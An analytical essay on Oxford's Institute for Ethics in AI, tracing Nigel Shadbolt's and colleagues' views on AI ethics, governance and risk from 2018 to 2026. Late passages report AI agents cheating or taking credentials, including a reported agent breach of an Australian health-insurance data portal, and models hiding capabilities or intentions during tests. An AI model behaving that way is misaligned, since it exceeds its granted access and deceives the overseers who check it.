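Shadbolt, Véliz and Tasioulas all looked to medical ethics for lessons, but Mittelstadt questioned the comparison at the same seminar. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he reports that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many had chosen principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics, which are to respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. He argues that such principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks.

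Doctors share the aim of patient health and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest, while a private AI company's main duty is to its shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor, while AI developers come from many fields with no common tradition. Hospitals have ethics committees and professional boards that turn broad principles into decisions about cases. A doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise, but a software engineer expelled from their professional body can usually go on working.

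Without those conditions, agreement on principles may mean little. Almost everyone thinks AI should be fair, but people hold reasonable but incompatible views about what fairness requires. Mittelstadt also cites a study in which the code of ethics of a leading computing association had little effect on software engineers' decisions. A review of wider research found that codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

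Mittelstadt agreed with Shadbolt that the codes were inadequate, but he wanted different remedies. He proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems and scrutinising companies' business models as well as individual engineers. The law has since moved somewhat in his direction, notably with the European Union's AI Act of 2024, although AI developers still don't need anything like a medical licence. His argument leaves philosophers plenty to do, because someone has to work out what "fair" should mean in a given case, but it gives much less reason to hope that they can repeat what they achieved in medicine.

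Tasioulas's comments in the Blog of the APA can be read as a reply to Mittelstadt, though he did not mention him. He said medical ethics has both positive and negative lessons. Its leading figures, including Warnock, Onora O'Neill and Tom Beauchamp, came to it as part of much broader philosophical work. He warned that it tends to become thin and bureaucratic, a matter of sitting on committees, when it is cut off from philosophy. He also accepted that AI affects too many areas of life for anyone to be an expert on all of them, so an ethicist needs both a grounding in a serious discipline and real knowledge of a particular field, such as medicine or war.

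This is sensible advice about how to do research, but it doesn't answer Mittelstadt's point about enforcement. It also fits poorly with the Warnock precedent, because Warnock changed the law by chairing a committee. Boards and licences gave medical ethics much of its force. Véliz was franker about the limits of medical ethics. She told the seminar that it had failed to regulate the drug industry properly, since a company could run a hundred trials and publish only the one that suggested its drug worked. She saw a similar challenge in AI, because companies do so much of the research.

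### From research to AI governance

The Institute tries to reach rule-makers through its Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which connects its researchers with figures from government, industry, charities and the arts. It says the programme "creates new pathways to impact for our research", and mentions partnerships with the BBC, international dialogues on digital rights and fellows' contributions to policy. In its account of its impact, the Institute does not identify a law or regulation that its work changed. Warnock's influence is much easier to trace, because one can compare the 1984 recommendations with the 1990 Act.

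Stern's 2025 reply to Tasioulas shows one way that influence might begin. An appeal judge took a philosopher's argument seriously and applied it to tools that courts already use. Most academic papers achieve less, but the reply is still some way from a new rule about AI in court.

The University of Oxford describes human rights and democracy as the two main themes of the Institute's work. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and a senior fellow of the programme, works on how human rights law should apply to AI. On 5 October 2026 the Institute held its first summit on the subject, where several speakers called for human rights to have a larger place in AI governance. The next day the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights.

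The timing is suggestive, but it is not evidence of influence on the resolution. Thirteen states had sponsored it, and its 23 operative paragraphs would have taken time to draft and negotiate. The Council had also passed resolutions on digital technology and human rights in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (2026), Shany mentions the coincidence with the word "incidentally" and claims no credit, though his earlier work may have influenced some of the people involved. He welcomes the resolution but thinks it "falls short in several ways".

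The Institute's conference on workers' voice in AI companies came closer to people with political power. It was planned for 20 November 2026 at the Palace of Westminster, with 100 places for policymakers, AI company staff, trade unionists and scholars. The Institute convened it with a labour centre at Harvard Law School, and the host was Beeban Kidron, one of the Institute's first outside advisers. The subject fits Mittelstadt's criticism. He had warned that employees who put the public's interests before their company's often suffer serious personal consequences, and that AI ethics had to deal with organisations as well as individuals.

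The programme, Democratic Intelligence's *AI*, listed a public pledge at the end of the day, with Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister and second deputy prime minister, as a speaker at that session. A pledge has no legal force, but a labour minister can propose legislation.

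## How Shadbolt has explained the mission in public

Shadbolt publicly argued for AI ethics before Oxford asked him to design an institute for it. In July 2018 he told Computer Weekly that Britain had a realistic chance to lead the world in the subject. Computer Weekly's *AI in the UK* traces that idea to a House of Lords report on AI and the economy. By then, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of social media data in political campaigns had made data ethics front-page news.

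### From national advantage to everyday data

Shadbolt's argument in 2018 was partly commercial. He suggested a "Warnock commission" on privacy and data, modelled on the inquiry into embryo research. He told Computer Weekly that if Britain could build regulators that balanced the competing interests as well as that inquiry had, it could credibly claim to be a good place to innovate with data. Glick (2018) linked this argument to competition with China in *The UK can and must be a world leader in ethical regulation*, writing that Britain could not match the billions China was spending on AI, but that China was unlikely to regulate it as Britain would.

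This is a fragile reason to care about ethics, because a country that adopts good rules to win business may drop them when they start to drive business away. Shadbolt also took a longer view in *The Digital Ape*, the book he wrote with Roger Hampson, a former London council chief executive. He said in TechTarget's *Nigel Shadbolt on why the UK is well placed to lead* (2018) that our ancestors made tools for 200,000 generations before modern humans appeared, and that those tools shaped our brains and the way we cooperate. On this view, people have always changed along with their technology and can try to influence the direction of that change.

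In his November 2019 talk, Shadbolt focused on how much the new institute would have to cover. He wanted it to study the use of data and algorithms in general, including the ways companies target and watch people on the web, and not only armed drones or face scanners. He said that even linear regression, a standard statistical method that predates computers, could raise ethical problems if someone used it to decide how to treat people.

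He gave the University of Oxford audience examples of four main worries. Facial recognition could be biased because of how engineers had trained it. Google DeepMind had built a system that found signs of disease in retinal scans, but there was a question whether patients had properly consented to the use of their data. Police forces were using data to predict crime, and China was building a social credit system. His own research group had tracked the data leaving a single phone app and found an extensive trade that nobody seemed to oversee. A few dominant platforms, in both East and West, were behind much of this.

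The eye scans are the most useful of these examples because they raise an ethical problem even though almost everyone would want the result. Ethicists who studied only sinister uses of AI would have missed it.

When Oxford announced the Institute's first academics in September 2020, Shadbolt put the aim more simply, telling TORCH that their research would help ensure that AI "augments" human experience rather than diminishes it. Hardly anyone would disagree with that aim, so it needed some detail, and he gave a little at the launch five months later.

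### Democracy and "natural stupidity"

Tasioulas opened the launch panel by explaining what the Institute meant by ethics (University of Oxford, 2021). He described ethics as the foundation of law, whereas technology companies often treat it as a softer alternative. People need ethical judgement, he argued, to decide what the law should regulate and how. But he added that in a democracy the authority to settle these questions belongs to citizens, not philosophers.

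He then asked Shadbolt about the claim in *The Digital Ape* that natural stupidity was more frightening than artificial intelligence. Shadbolt replied that AI consisted of many programs, each tuned to a narrow task, which at best would empower people and at worst would "oppress and disenfranchise us". He said people would make that choice, and he set aside the possibility of a self-aware machine making it for them because that was unlikely any time soon. If we did put machines in charge of us, he said, the stupidity would be ours.

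The other two panellists mostly agreed about responsibility. Cohen rejected officials' excuse that "the algorithm did it", saying that there are infinitely many algorithms and somebody picked this one. Landemore said that an airline passenger may not care whether the pilot is a robot, but a person receiving a criminal sentence cares very much about the reasons for it. Shadbolt favoured an older kind of AI system that criticised a person's decision and left the person to make it.

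He went further on privacy than he had in 2019. He said individual consent could not cover every use of data, especially during a pandemic, but researchers could run their models on patient records inside secure data centres, so the records never had to leave. He also mentioned new institutions, such as cooperatives, that could look after people's data for them. Landemore asked who should decide how much privacy to give up, and wanted randomly chosen citizens to do it. Cohen thought the argument over privacy in Covid apps had distracted people from the harder work of helping the sick get tested and isolate.

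Tasioulas also read out the sociologist Shoshana Zuboff's claim that technology companies had carried out an "epistemic coup" by taking control of who knows what. Cohen called this "incredibly exaggerated", and Landemore blamed politicians who had failed to regulate. Shadbolt, a founder of the Open Data Institute, wanted to see the data first. He said that neither citizens nor regulators could tell where personal information was going or how much of it a few companies held, and that if they could, they would know which fears were real.

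That is a sensible first step, but it does not settle what to do about a company that turns out to hold too much. His other suggestion for democracy was online citizen science, in which thousands of volunteers collect or clean up research data. He praised it as a broader way of taking part in public life. It does broaden participation, but it gives the volunteers no say over laws.

### Six ways to contain AI

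In May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern machine learning, resigned from Google and warned about the technology. Within days, Tasioulas and Shadbolt responded in The Sunday Times' *Time is running out* (2023) with six proposals:

1. **Don't fall prey to the doom-mongers.** Take experts' fears seriously, but remember that experts are prone to gloom, to awe of powerful machines and to overrating their own field.
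2. **Just because we can, it doesn't mean we should.** People can still choose what role AI has in their lives, and market pressure does not excuse a company that tests unsafe products on the public.
3. **Don't over-regulate.** Existing legal principles can handle many cases by holding responsible whoever uses, makes or sells the system. The European Union's proposed AI Act might prove too complex.
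4. **Stop following the "ethical experts".** Ethics is not a technical speciality, so informed citizens should debate AI, as they have on Taiwan's online platform Polis.
5. **Search for a truce in the AI arms race.** Leading democracies should agree on guidelines, then see how far they must dilute them to bring in China.
6. **Help it become a force for good.** AI can improve medicine, climate research and the arts.

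The fourth heading is odd advice from two members of an ethics institute. They were arguing against Stuart Russell's view of ethics as satisfying preferences, which Tasioulas had already criticised in 2022.

The third marks a change from 2018, when Shadbolt wanted a data regulator based on the Warnock model. Here he and Tasioulas warned against creating a special legal scheme for a new technology. The two positions are compatible if data needs a regulator and AI in general does not, but Shadbolt and Tasioulas did not explain where to draw that line.

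The first and fifth proposals are also in tension. Tasioulas and Shadbolt compared the global system they wanted to nuclear arms control. Dealing with a biased loan program doesn't require that kind of treaty, so they evidently thought some of the dangers were very large.

### *As If Human*

Shadbolt's fullest account of AI ethics is *As If Human* (2024), his second book with Hampson. He discussed it that November with Charles Godfray, a member of the Institute's Advisory Council, at the Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* (2024).

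According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, Shadbolt and Hampson start from the claim that AI is electrons moving through silicon and metal and is not human in any way, however much people chat to it as a friend. But people design, build and sell AI systems, and someone can lose their liberty or their children as a result. Shadbolt and Hampson argue that to keep anyone accountable, we should judge what these systems produce "as if they embodied moral agency".

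Shadbolt and Hampson want to raise the standard that machines must meet, and they doubt that a machine can be virtuous. Their position is easily mistaken for advice to be kind to machines. Michael Ignatieff, who chaired the Advisory Council, summed up the book in a blurb reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online as "treat machines like human beings and demand they treat us that way too". The second half of his summary is closer to the book.

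Suppose a court uses a program to estimate how likely a convicted man is to reoffend. It gives him a high score, and the judge adds two years to his sentence. The program learned from arrest records, and police had made more arrests in his neighbourhood because they patrolled it more heavily.

If a probation officer had written the same report, the court would ask for the reasons behind it and whether a similar man from another district would have got the same assessment. It would reject the report if the officer could not answer. Under Shadbolt and Hampson's rule, the program's output must pass the same test. This is a real gain because it stops a court from accepting a worse explanation from a computer than it would from a person.

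The rule is less helpful once the program has failed the test. The court can reprimand an officer, but blaming the program achieves nothing, so someone has to decide how much of the fault lies with the company that built it, the officials who bought it and the judge who relied on it. The 2023 article listed these parties but left their shares of the fault to depend on the situation. The human standard is also too low in one respect. A faulty program can repeat its mistake in every court that uses it, rather than in one caseload as a prejudiced officer would, so it needs statistical testing that nobody would demand of an officer.

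The book ends with seven "proverbs", one of which is that people have a right to be judged by humans if they wish. The man in this case did have a human judge, but that protected him only if the judge was willing to disagree with the score. The words "if they wish" would also let a defendant who distrusts the local judges choose the machine, whereas Tasioulas thinks something valuable would be lost even if the machine's verdicts were better.

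### The October 2026 interview

Shadbolt gave an interview to Xinhua, China's state news agency, at an AI conference in the Netherlands on 7 October 2026. *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert* (Shao, 2026) reports three concerns.

One was misuse, because the abilities that help scientists find new drugs could also help people commit fraud, attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. Misuse was closest to what Shadbolt had said since 2018, because it still involves a person choosing to do harm.

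Shadbolt also worried that AI systems might pursue the goals people give them in ways their developers had not anticipated, such as by cheating, breaking into other systems or obtaining passwords and other credentials. As an example, Shao cites a report that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal linked to Australia's public health insurance system that June. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.

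The remaining concern was that advanced AI might eventually become hard to control. Shadbolt said his main focus was not existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. But he wanted researchers to keep studying recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves.

Shadbolt thought that regulation and technical safeguards were necessary but might not be enough, so developers should also encode values in the systems. He then asked how anyone could be confident that a model would not be persuaded into "cheating, lying or pretending to be less capable than it is". This is a serious problem for his remedy, because developers check a model's values largely by watching how it behaves, and a model that can hide its abilities during a test might also hide its intentions.

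Shadbolt also addressed the question of whose values to encode, and did not want to impose a single ethical tradition on the world. He mentioned utilitarianism, social contract theory, rule-based ethics and traditions that stress respect and social obligation, and saw parallels between some of their principles and Confucian thought. He said he would "like to believe" that people could agree on some shared values.

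Mittelstadt's criticism of AI principles suggests that agreement on a word like "fairness" would not achieve much. Cohen was more hopeful at the launch, saying that people who disagree about the definition of fairness often agree about cases. He said he knew nobody who thought it fair that speech recognition made more errors with African American English. Shadbolt's hope is more plausible if it starts from cases like that, but agreement would still be harder across countries, especially about what a government may do to its own citizens. In 2019 Shadbolt had included China's social credit system among his worries, but the published Xinhua interview does not mention state surveillance.

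### What changed after 2019

Shadbolt's view of where the danger lies has changed the most. In 2019 and 2021 he talked about people who misuse data or use a narrow program in the wrong setting. By 2026 he was also talking about systems that might deceive the people in charge of them. In 2021 he was concerned with the values of the people choosing how to use AI, and he now wants values inside the machine as well. *As If Human* had already included this idea in a proverb that AI is ethical only if it embodies the best human values.

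His attitude to other countries has changed too. In 2018 he saw ethics as something Britain could be better at than its rivals, but by 2026 he hoped they could share it.

Much else in his account has stayed the same. Consent, which he had raised over the eye scans, came up again in 2026 alongside intellectual property and the sharing of economic benefits. He still sees AI as one continuous field. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt FREng FRS*, he said generative AI was "really just the latest variant" of a field that goes back to Alan Turing. This long view is a good guard against hype, but it can also make a new kind of problem look like an old one.

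### Should existential risk come first?

The day after Shadbolt spoke to Xinhua, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). The title is his advice to staff at the companies building the most advanced systems, and it suggests that he sees safety as more than a secondary problem.

Shadbolt accepts that loss of control is worth studying, so the dispute is over whether to put present harms first, as he does. The best reason to do so is that present harms have known victims and identifiable culprits, and work on them is useful whatever happens later. A rule requiring companies to test their agents before release would protect health records now, and would matter even more if the agents became stronger. Nobody knows what a superintelligent system would be like, so researchers who study it may prepare for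 the wrong thing. Talk of extinction can also draw attention away from what companies are doing today.

The best reason on the other side is that some mistakes cannot be undone. A court can quash a sentence and a company can withdraw a biased program, but if people lost control of systems more capable than themselves, nobody could put it right. Safeguards would have to be in place beforehand, while companies are racing to build those systems.

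The 2023 article did not answer this. Experts may well be prone to doom-mongering, but that does not show that their forecast is wrong, and people who sell AI have reasons to be too optimistic. Rejecting Russell's account of ethics does not help either. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell described a decade of research on how people can "maintain power, forever" over entities more powerful than they are. That question remains even if ethics has nothing to do with maximising preferences.

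Shadbolt had a better case for leaving loss of control aside in 2021, when he could describe AI as a collection of narrow programs. General-purpose agents have made that description out of date, and an agent that obtains passwords without permission has already escaped control in a small way. A philosophy institute with one computer scientist on its academic staff can reasonably concentrate on other things, provided that someone else does this work, but governments should not adopt its priorities. Shadbolt's favourite precedent is a reason not to wait, because Parliament adopted Warnock's fourteen-day limit in 1990, before any laboratory could keep a human embryo alive that long.
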